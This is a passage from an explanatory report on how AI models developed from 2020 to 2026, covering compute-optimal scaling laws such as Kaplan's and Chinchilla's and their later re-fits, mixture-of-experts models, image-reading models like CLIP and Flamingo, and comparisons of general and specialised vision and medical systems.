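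A supporter of Drexler's picture can reply that how a model acquires its abilities doesn't determine how people use them. A company can deploy one general model as a hundred separate services. The copy that translates invoices might receive only invoices, have no access to email or the internet, and keep no memory between documents. OpenAI's API already worked a little like this in 2020, with a single model behind many customers' products.

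This reply preserves much of Drexler's forecast but changes the source of the safety. A translation system trained only on translations can't write malware because it has never learned how. A general model restricted to invoices may well have that ability, so safety depends on the software around it and the decisions of whoever controls that software.

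## 2021 to 2023: larger models, and the finding that they needed more data

After GPT-3, developers kept making language models larger, but most of them trained on about as much text as OpenAI had used:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
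| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | about 780 billion | 1.4 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the ratio for PaLM and notes that both GPT-3 and PaLM were close to what the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues recommended. In their fit, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27.

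Microsoft and Nvidia went further than this advice with Megatron-Turing, which took about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute to train. Scaling up from GPT-3 with Kaplan's exponents would have meant roughly 360 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. The companies instead used three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and slightly less text. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes the engineering this took. Training needs 20 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than 10 terabytes in total, so just holding the model takes over 130 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

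DeepMind assembled 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and code for Gopher, but trained it on only about an eighth of the tokens. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared Gopher with five smaller models, of up to 7.1 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Gopher beat the best of the five by a relative 25% or more on about half of 152 tasks. It gained most in medicine, science and the humanities, and least in mathematics, logic and common sense. On high-school mathematics it did worse than a smaller model, and Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems.

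Gopher had mixed results against specialised systems. It scored 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compared with 48.9% for a T5 model fine-tuned on question answering, and it slightly beat the best specialised system at checking claims against supplied evidence. But it scored only 71.6% on the high-school part of RACE, a benchmark of English reading exams, compared with 90.5% for a group of fine-tuned ALBERT models. ALBERT has less than a thousandth of Gopher's parameters. Rae and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may improve reading comprehension itself, or that the dataset may contain patterns a fine-tuned model can exploit.

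### Three ways to find the best size

Another DeepMind team then asked whether Gopher was the best model that its compute could have bought. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance of size and text, called the compute-optimal one, in three ways:

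1. They trained models of many sizes for four different lengths of time each. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found which model had reached the lowest loss, and fitted a trend to the winners.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Within a budget, a larger model gets less text. Very small models did badly because they lacked capacity, and very large ones because they saw too little text, so a graph of loss against size formed a valley. The lowest point gave the best size for that budget.
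3. They fitted one formula to the final losses from all these runs.

The first method gave exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and training tokens, the second gave 0.49 and 0.51, and the third gave 0.46 and 0.54. These results suggest that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in step, each about tripling when compute increases tenfold. The first two methods imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

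The team also tested the two sets of advice directly. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the best model size is about 4.7 billion parameters by Kaplan's formulas and about 2.9 billion by Hoffmann's first method. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

The formula from the third method, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

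The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, and Kaplan's formulas had no such term. The second is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Once one of the last two is small, reducing it further barely lowers the total loss, so compute is better used to reduce the other.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for a model trained with Gopher's compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much training text.

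Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points above Gopher; human experts score about 90%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

On several older benchmarks, the improvement was smaller. These are accuracies without examples in the prompt, as Hoffmann and colleagues list them:

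| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing | Gopher | Chinchilla | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.9 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 93.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 90.1 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 60.5 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 83.7 | 91.4 |

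Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing on three of the four benchmarks with less than a seventh of the parameters. The fine-tuned systems still led it by 8 to 16 points, so a better balance of model size and training text was not enough to match them. On high-school RACE, though, Chinchilla scored 82.3%, which put it roughly half as far behind fine-tuned ALBERT as Gopher had been.

Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from changes other than the extra text. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored the parameters at higher precision during training and altered the tokenizer slightly. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and higher precision clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text from the same collection, so its training data was more likely to include test questions. For this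 reason, Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on MMLU than on text-prediction scores. They also had only two training runs at this scale. The result is still convincing because the smaller experiments had predicted it.

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it needed only about a quarter of the computation to process each token, which made it cheaper to use.

### What the formula implies for GPT-3

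By the same reasoning, GPT-3 was too large for its compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives these losses:

| | GPT-3 as built | Same compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.03 trillion |
| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.69 | 1.69 |
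| Extra loss from limited size | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Predicted total | 2.00 | 1.96 |

These losses apply to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they can't be compared with the 1.73 that GPT-3 reached on OpenAI's own data.

Lowering the loss by another 0.04 in other ways would take much more compute. According to the formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% of the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives similar figures. It estimates that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's has the same effect as using 1.75 times as much compute for models like GPT-2 and four times as much for models like PaLM.

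Training GPT-3 on enough text for its 175 billion parameters would have taken far more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of this size needs around 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI used. They estimate 11 trillion for a model with 520 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Megatron-Turing has.

### Why Kaplan's team got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that training ends with small adjustments. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, whatever the amount of text. A model partway through a long schedule is still making large adjustments, so its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to stop there. This makes training on small amounts of text look less effective than it is. Hoffmann's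 team also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that trends fitted to very small models differ from those fitted to larger ones.

Later experiments suggest that the schedule mattered less than how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors. These are a tiny share of the total in a large model but can be most of it in a small one. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) fitted a formula relating total parameters to non-embedding parameters. By that formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. The non-embedding count grows a thousandfold between these two models while the total grows only about 180-fold, so leaving out the embeddings makes the best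 model size appear to grow faster than it does.

Pearce and Song checked whether this was enough to explain the disagreement. They took Hoffmann's formula, removed the embedding parameters and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. The exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's type of learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation requires it to fall.

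In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and found three causes of its disagreement with Hoffmann's. Kaplan's team left out the computation done by the model's last layer, used an unsuitable warmup (the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises) and did not tune the optimiser separately for each model size. Correcting all three brought the result into close agreement with Hoffmann's. The two papers explain the error differently, but both support Hoffmann's exponents and trace part of the error to omitted parameters or computation that matter much more in small models.

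### The 2024 re-fit

Hoffmann's conclusion held up better than his team's formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the team's third method. They didn't have the original data, so they extracted 240 data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper, using each point's position to find the model's size and compute, and its colour to find the loss.

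The published formula fitted these points badly for two reasons. The paper had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the training term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, the program that searched for the best-fitting values stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a margin of error as narrow as the one published for the exponents would have required about 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500.

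The corrected formula is:

L = 1.82 + 482.0 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the results of the other two methods and the way DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. The corrected formula implies about 20, so the re-fit strengthened the main recommendation.

The corrected formula also makes GPT-3's design look less wasteful. Using the same compute to train the smaller model lowers the predicted loss from 2.01 to 1.99, less than half the improvement the original formula gives. Matching GPT-3 would take about 60% of its compute, instead of the 40% given by the original formula.

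### How far to trust such fits

The two formulas predict almost the same loss for GPT-3, 2.00 and 2.01, although the number above D is five times as large in one as in the other. Many combinations of values fit the same data about equally well, and Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 for their estimate of 2,085. The choice of values matters when someone uses the formula for more than predicting the loss of a similar model. The original formula puts GPT-3 0.31 above the lowest possible loss and the corrected one puts it only 0.19 above, which gives quite different impressions of how much better a model could become at predicting text.

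Lilian Weng, a former vice president of safety research at OpenAI, discusses this problem in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), in a section on the "trickiness" of fitting scaling laws in practice that includes a toy simulation. DeepTech深科技's Chinese account of her post, *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), describes the formula in its headline as less reliable than the AI industry's trust in it would suggest. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) also warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting procedure can each change the result, and that published estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differ.

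Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of experiments. If a team gives every model about 20 tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of text always rise together, and the team can't tell from the fit which of them lowered the loss. The data matter as well. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

The formula also fails outside the conditions it was fitted to. For a model trained on only 1,000 tokens, the original version's training term alone adds about 59 to the predicted loss, whereas a model that gave equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in DeepMind's vocabulary would have a loss of only 10.4. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) point out this flaw and two others. The formula can't represent a model memorising a small dataset, and it doesn't distinguish new text from text repeated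 in training.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact coefficients, especially in predictions for much larger models. The practical advice is better supported, because three methods, a direct comparison at 10²¹ operations and Chinchilla itself all favoured training smaller models on more text than was then usual. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust.

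### Training small models for longer

Developers now often deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which can exceed the cost of training if enough people use it. A developer may therefore "over-train" a small model, spending more on training to get one that costs less to run.

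Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, is an extreme case. According to the blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question*, Meta trained it on 1,875 tokens per parameter, or about 15 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off:

| | Over-trained model | Compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 33 billion |
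| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 660 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Operations to process one token | 16 billion | 66 billion |

The smaller model takes over five times as much compute to train but only a quarter as much to run. Its total compute becomes lower after it has processed about 12 trillion tokens in use, which is plausible for a popular product. This estimate is approximate because the formula comes from models trained on at most 500 billion tokens. A small model also fits more easily on cheap hardware, which this calculation does not account for.

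### Total and active parameters

With over-training, a model's size no longer indicated how much compute had been used to train it. Mixture-of-experts models also made size ambiguous, because they use only some of their parameters on each token, whereas a dense model such as GPT-3 uses all of them. Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

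Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses and 64 experts with 1 billion each, and the router picks two experts per token. The model has 74 billion parameters in total, all of which have to be stored, but only 12 billion are active for any one token. Because the active parameters determine most of the computation, training the model takes about as much computation as training a dense model with 12 billion parameters. If it is trained on a trillion tokens, that is about 14 tokens per total parameter but 83 per active one. A rule of 20 tokens per parameter then gives no clear guidance, because the model is under-trained if all its parameters count and over-trained if only the active ones do.

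Mixture-of-experts models are older than Chinchilla. Google's Switch Transformer, from 2021, had 1.7 trillion parameters, and its GLaM model had 1.2 trillion. The Megatron-Turing team called its model the largest "monolithic" one to exclude such designs, and doubted that a mixture-of-experts model would get as much out of each parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that adding experts helps less as models grow, but note that those experiments used a fixed amount of text and may have underestimated the benefit.

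"Larger" can therefore refer to total parameters, active parameters or training compute, and these measures can rank models differently. Gopher has 35 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took less compute to train. The Chinese computer scientist Tang Jie prefers compute as the measure of scale. 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力*, an August 2026 article about his views, describes parameters as only a storehouse of knowledge and compute as what really determines intelligence. Compute works as a measure for both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but it doesn't capture how well a developer uses it. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with about the same amount of compute, yet their MMLU scores differed by almost eight points.

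## 2021 to 2026: general models that read images, compared with specialised vision systems

GPT-3 and Chinchilla processed only text. In 2020, computer vision still worked much as language processing had before GPT-3. Developers usually pretrained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and then trained it further for a particular task. Such a system can choose only among the categories in its labelled data, so adding a category takes more labelled pictures.

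### CLIP: learning from captions

OpenAI's CLIP learned from captions instead of category labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

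CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the lists have the same length so that software can compare them. A training step works like this:

1. The software takes 32,768 images with their captions and runs them all through the encoders.
2. It measures how similar each image's list is to each caption's list, which takes about a billion comparisons.
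3. It adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs become more similar and the mismatched ones less similar.

The researchers had first tried training a model to write each caption word for word. A simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast, and training a model to match images with captions instead was another four times as efficient. People write many different things next to similar photographs, so predicting the exact words is hard and mostly unnecessary.

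To classify images without labelled examples, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a heron," and CLIP picks the category whose caption is most similar to the image. The wording affects accuracy, as it did for GPT-3. "Crane" on its own could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Adding "A photo of a" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 wordings added another 3.5.

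CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The best specialised system at the time scored 88.4%.

Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with a simple classifier on 27 datasets. For each dataset, they trained the classifier on features that ResNet-50 extracted from the labelled training images. CLIP used none of these labels but did better on 16 of the 27 datasets. It led by more than 20 percentage points on cars and food, and trailed by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft. It was weak on satellite images, tumours in lymph-node tissue, counting objects, and judging the distance to the nearest car. On handwritten digits it scored 88%, less than a basic classifier trained on raw pixels. The researchers found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data, so CLIP probably relied on having trained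 on images similar to most test images.

ResNet-50's features were also a fairly weak baseline, well below the record on most of the datasets. Radford and colleagues estimated that CLIP would need about 1,000 times as much compute to match the best specialised systems overall, which was impossible with the hardware of 2021. This was a long extrapolation, because they had measured error over only a 44-fold range of compute. Average error fell steadily across that range, but the trend on individual datasets was much noisier.

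CLIP also provided evidence on whether training on a benchmark's own data inflates the score, as Brown and colleagues had suspected. CLIP's developers tested it on seven other image collections that include sketches, video frames and other pictures unlike ImageNet's usual photographs. Models trained on ImageNet do much worse on these collections than on ImageNet, and CLIP reduced that drop by up to 75%. When they fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, its ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average on the other seven collections fell slightly, so most of the gain was specific to ImageNet.

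### Flamingo: adding vision to a language model

CLIP can choose between captions but cannot write one. DeepMind addressed this by connecting a vision encoder to its language model Chinchilla. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, describe how the combined model processes a picture:

1. A vision encoder, pretrained by matching images to text much as CLIP was, turns the picture into a grid of features.
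2. A small network condenses the grid into 64 visual tokens, whatever the size of the picture or the length of the video.
3. New layers, placed between Chinchilla's existing ones, let the model use the visual tokens as it predicts the next word.

Training changed only the small network and the new layers, while both pretrained parts stayed frozen. Each new layer's output was initially multiplied by zero, so at first the model produced the same text as Chinchilla would. In a 3-billion-parameter version, training the language model as well lowered an overall score from 70.7 to 62.7, because the model lost some of what it had learned from text.

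DeepMind trained Flamingo on three sources: 43 million web pages with the pictures left in their original places, about 2.1 billion captioned images, and 27 million short videos. Of the three sources, removing the web pages lowered the small version's score the most, to 53.4. A page that alternates between pictures and text resembles a few-shot prompt, which may be why the pages were so useful.

With 32 examples in its prompt, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned system on 6 of 16 benchmarks. It lost on nine, and one had no fine-tuned record. These are some of the results, with captions scored by a measure of overlap that can exceed 100:

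| Benchmark | Flamingo, 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system | Labelled examples used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| iVQA (questions about videos) | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
| Flickr30K (captions) | 75.4 | 67.4 | 30,000 |
| OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| HatefulMemes (spotting hateful memes) | 70.0 | 79.1 | 9,000 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
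| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 37.9 | 54.7 | 20,000 |
| COCO (captions) | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |

Like GPT-3, Flamingo lost to specialised systems more often than it beat them, but it won a larger share of its comparisons. The amount of labelled data the specialised systems had used seems to explain part of this result. Flamingo beat none of the five systems that had used more than 100,000 labelled examples, and six of the other ten. Larger versions of Flamingo, like larger versions of GPT-3, also performed better and made better use of additional examples.

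Unlike the GPT-3 team, Alayrac and colleagues also fine-tuned their model, using the nine benchmarks where it had lost, and it set new records on five of them. On VQAv2 its score rose from 67.6 to 82.0, just above the previous record of 81.3. The fine-tuned version also processed images at higher resolution, so labelled data may not account for the whole gain. Still, on these five benchmarks the few-shot method fairly clearly limited the model's scores more than any lack of ability did.

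### Training on text and images together

DeepMind trained Flamingo's two main parts separately before joining them. A developer can instead train one network on text and images from the start. In the simplest design, called early fusion, software cuts each picture into small squares and converts each square into a vector as long as a text token's. A single Transformer then processes words and squares in one sequence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, fills 256 places in the sequence. In late fusion, a separate vision encoder processes the picture first.

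OpenAI had already found that scaling laws apply beyond text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers to predict images, video, and text paired with images, one token at a time. In each case, the loss followed the same formula:

L = L∞ + (C₀ ÷ C)^α

L∞ is the unavoidable loss, as in Hoffmann's formula, C is training compute, and C₀ and α are fitted to the data. These are some of the fits:

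| Data | Unavoidable loss | α | Fall in the remaining loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Text (GPT-3's data) | could not be estimated | 0.048 | 10% of the whole loss |

The percentages for images and video look better than the one for text, but they apply only to the avoidable part of the loss, which is small for a good image model.

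Improving a model can still be useful when its loss is close to that level. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify ImageNet pictures and found that classification kept improving with model size, even after the loss at predicting pixels had nearly stopped falling. This supports Branwen's argument that the last small improvements in prediction can matter a lot, since much of what identifies an object may be in the final few bits.

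The study's advice on model size has held up less well. It found that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.7 for every kind of data, close to the figure that Kaplan's team reported and Hoffmann's team later corrected. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) found exponents of 0.53 for model size and 0.47 for the amount of training data in early-fusion models, so the two should grow at roughly the same rate for these models too.

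Shukor's team, mostly at Apple, trained 457 models on captioned images, web pages with pictures, and plain text. Ten times as much compute lowered the average loss by about 11%, almost the same reduction as for GPT-3. The loss fell by 13% on captions and 9% on plain text. Early and late fusion reached about the same loss for the same compute, but early fusion needed fewer parameters and less memory. A mixture-of-experts version did better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Some of its experts came to handle mainly images or mainly text without being assigned to either.

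The fitted formula predicted the loss of 8-billion-parameter models, larger than any used in the fit, with an average error of about 0.6%. Shukor and colleagues caution that the formula may not extend to extremely large models, and that the link between loss and performance on tasks needs more study. Their models produce only text. A model can learn to predict the caption "a dog asleep on a sofa" without learning exactly where the dog ends and the sofa begins, so a lower loss on captions doesn't guarantee precise vision.

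### Documents, charts and visual reasoning in 2026

General models are now about as good as people at reading documents and charts. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six general models on 34 visual abilities in September 2026. The best overall was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | Range of the other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
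| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.5–91.7 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics problems with figures | 92.5 | 78.8–82.3 | 78.7 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 57.6–67.5 | 87.0 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |

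All six models beat the human score on documents and charts. Counting, one of CLIP's weaknesses, is still 11 points below human level. The study gives no specialised system's score for any of these abilities, so it doesn't show whether a dedicated document reader would do better.

### Detection, segmentation and depth

Specialised systems have kept more of their lead on tasks that require an exact location or measurement, such as object detection (drawing a box around each object), segmentation (marking which pixels belong to each object or region) and depth estimation (working out how far each part of the scene is from the camera).

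In 2025, general models were well behind specialised systems on all three tasks. Most could answer only in text, so Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues broke each task into questions with short answers (*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, 2025). To find a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into a 3 × 3 grid, asked the model which cells contained part of the sheep, discarded the other cells and repeated the process on what remained. For depth, they picked pairs of small regions and asked which was farther away.

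This procedure limits precision, so the researchers also imposed it on the specialised systems:

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialised system | Specialised system with the same restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (ImageNet accuracy, %) | 77.2 | 90.9 | not tested |
| Detection (average precision) | 60.6 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Segmentation (average overlap, %) | 44.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Depth (correlation with the true order) | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

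A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The restrictions explain little of GPT-4o's deficit on detection or segmentation, and about a third of its deficit on depth. How the question was asked affected GPT-4o's own results much more. When Ramachandran and colleagues asked it directly for a box's coordinates, its detection score was only 17.7.

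By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had overtaken the specialised systems that Rasheed and colleagues chose for detection and segmentation, but not those for several other tasks:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Segmentation in video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating the joints of a person's body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Locating things in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
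| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |

The two wins are progress, but they don't mean that Astra would beat the specialised systems in the 2025 study, because the tests and the competitors were different. The segmentation benchmark appears to be ReasonSeg, which probably favours a language model because the system must first work out from a sentence what to outline. Detection scores also varied widely among general models, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max scoring 87.0 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring 31.1.

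General models can make mistakes in tasks that require accuracy down to the pixel, as the restoration result shows. Given a dark photograph of four pins in a bowling alley, Astra and the image generator it was directing produced a bright, convincing picture with five pins. The specialised system's version was faithful to the original.

A stricter test gave similar results. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on 54 classic vision tasks in November 2026. Each model could view the image but had to write a program that drew the answer. The program then ran without access to the image, so the model could not get its answer from an edge detector or another ready-made tool. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol tied for second with 60.2. Every model scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the general content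 right than for placing it precisely.

Tang and colleagues also ran specialised systems on these tasks, with direct access to the pixels. A system that estimates motion between video frames scored 60.3, against 57.4 for the best general model, and one that detects a photograph's correct orientation scored 92.8, against 84.7. But where no specialised system fitted the task exactly, the researchers often had to adapt one made for another, and many of these did very badly. The specialised systems averaged only 24.6, even with a different method for each task. A specialised system's advantage can disappear when the task changes slightly. However, most tasks in MarrBench have one test input, which each model attempted once, so a gap on a single task could easily be due to chance.

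Some of the remaining gap probably comes from what developers train general models to do. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* predicted that general models would catch up once developers trained them directly on these tasks, and two papers from July 2026 are consistent with that prediction. *MODUS* describes a single model for many kinds of data that estimates depth about as well as systems built only to estimate depth. *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* describes SenseNova-Vision, a single model that handles detection, segmentation and depth. It scored 53.7 on a standard detection benchmark, compared with 47.1 for another general model, but that comparison does not include the best dedicated detectors.

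A general model can also call a specialised one as a tool. Rasheed and colleagues found that this helped considerably with locating things in satellite images. Letting a model reason for longer also helped on some tasks, but it could multiply the cost by as much as 13, sometimes for little improvement.

### Medical imaging

Medical images combine the things general models do well, such as answering questions that draw on textbook knowledge, with the precise visual judgements they find hard. The results for GPT-6 Astra vary accordingly:

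| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions with medical images | 86.0 | 81.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.5 for people |
| Locating findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 for a specialised system |
| Locating structures in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 for a specialised system |
| Identifying cell nuclei and tissue types under a microscope | 23.8 | 57.1 for a specialised system, 82.0 for people |

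The win on exam questions was over an earlier general model, so it doesn't show how general models compare with specialised systems. The specialised system for 3D scans is a fairly weak comparison because it dates from 2024 and uses a small language model, Llama 2 7B. In the microscope images, Astra could often find and outline a nucleus but not identify its type. The gap was even larger on one MarrBench task, tracing blood vessels in the retina, where a specialised network scored 97.5 and the best general model scored 18.8. That network worked directly from the pixels, an advantage the general models did not have.

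Diagnosis is harder than describing an image. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five general models on 50 difficult cases from several types of scan. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on brain scans, general models were much better at recognising the type of scan than at diagnosing the patient, and were worst at naming disease subtypes. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Astra's gains on other visual tasks suggest that newer models would do better, but exam-style questions can't replace repeating the tests on real cases.

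Specialised systems have stronger evidence from patients, at least in breast cancer screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by a specialised AI system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that the system reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the group with AI support, but this difference could have been due to chance.

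The trial's 80.5% and GPT-5's 30% are not directly comparable. Radiology's Last Exam consists of hard cases covering many diseases, and the models had to name the diagnosis without help. Screening involves checking one type of image for one disease, almost always in a healthy woman, and the Swedish radiologists had the system's help. Accuracy would also be a poor measure for screening. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a program that always answered "no cancer" would be right 99.4% of the time but miss every case.

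The trial did not include a general model, so it can't show that specialised systems read mammograms better than general ones. It does show that a specialised system can improve care. To show the same for a general model, researchers would need to use it in ordinary screening and count both the cancers it missed and the healthy women it caused doctors to call back.

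## 2020 to 2026: whether new abilities can be predicted from scale

Scaling laws let developers estimate a model's loss before they train it. But they can't tell from a loss of 1.9 whether the model can add two numbers or write a working program. GPT-3's arithmetic scores were an early sign that abilities are harder to predict than loss.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind and 50 solved examples in the prompt. The model had to write the exact answer and got no credit for having most of the digits right. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the ten kinds:

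| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
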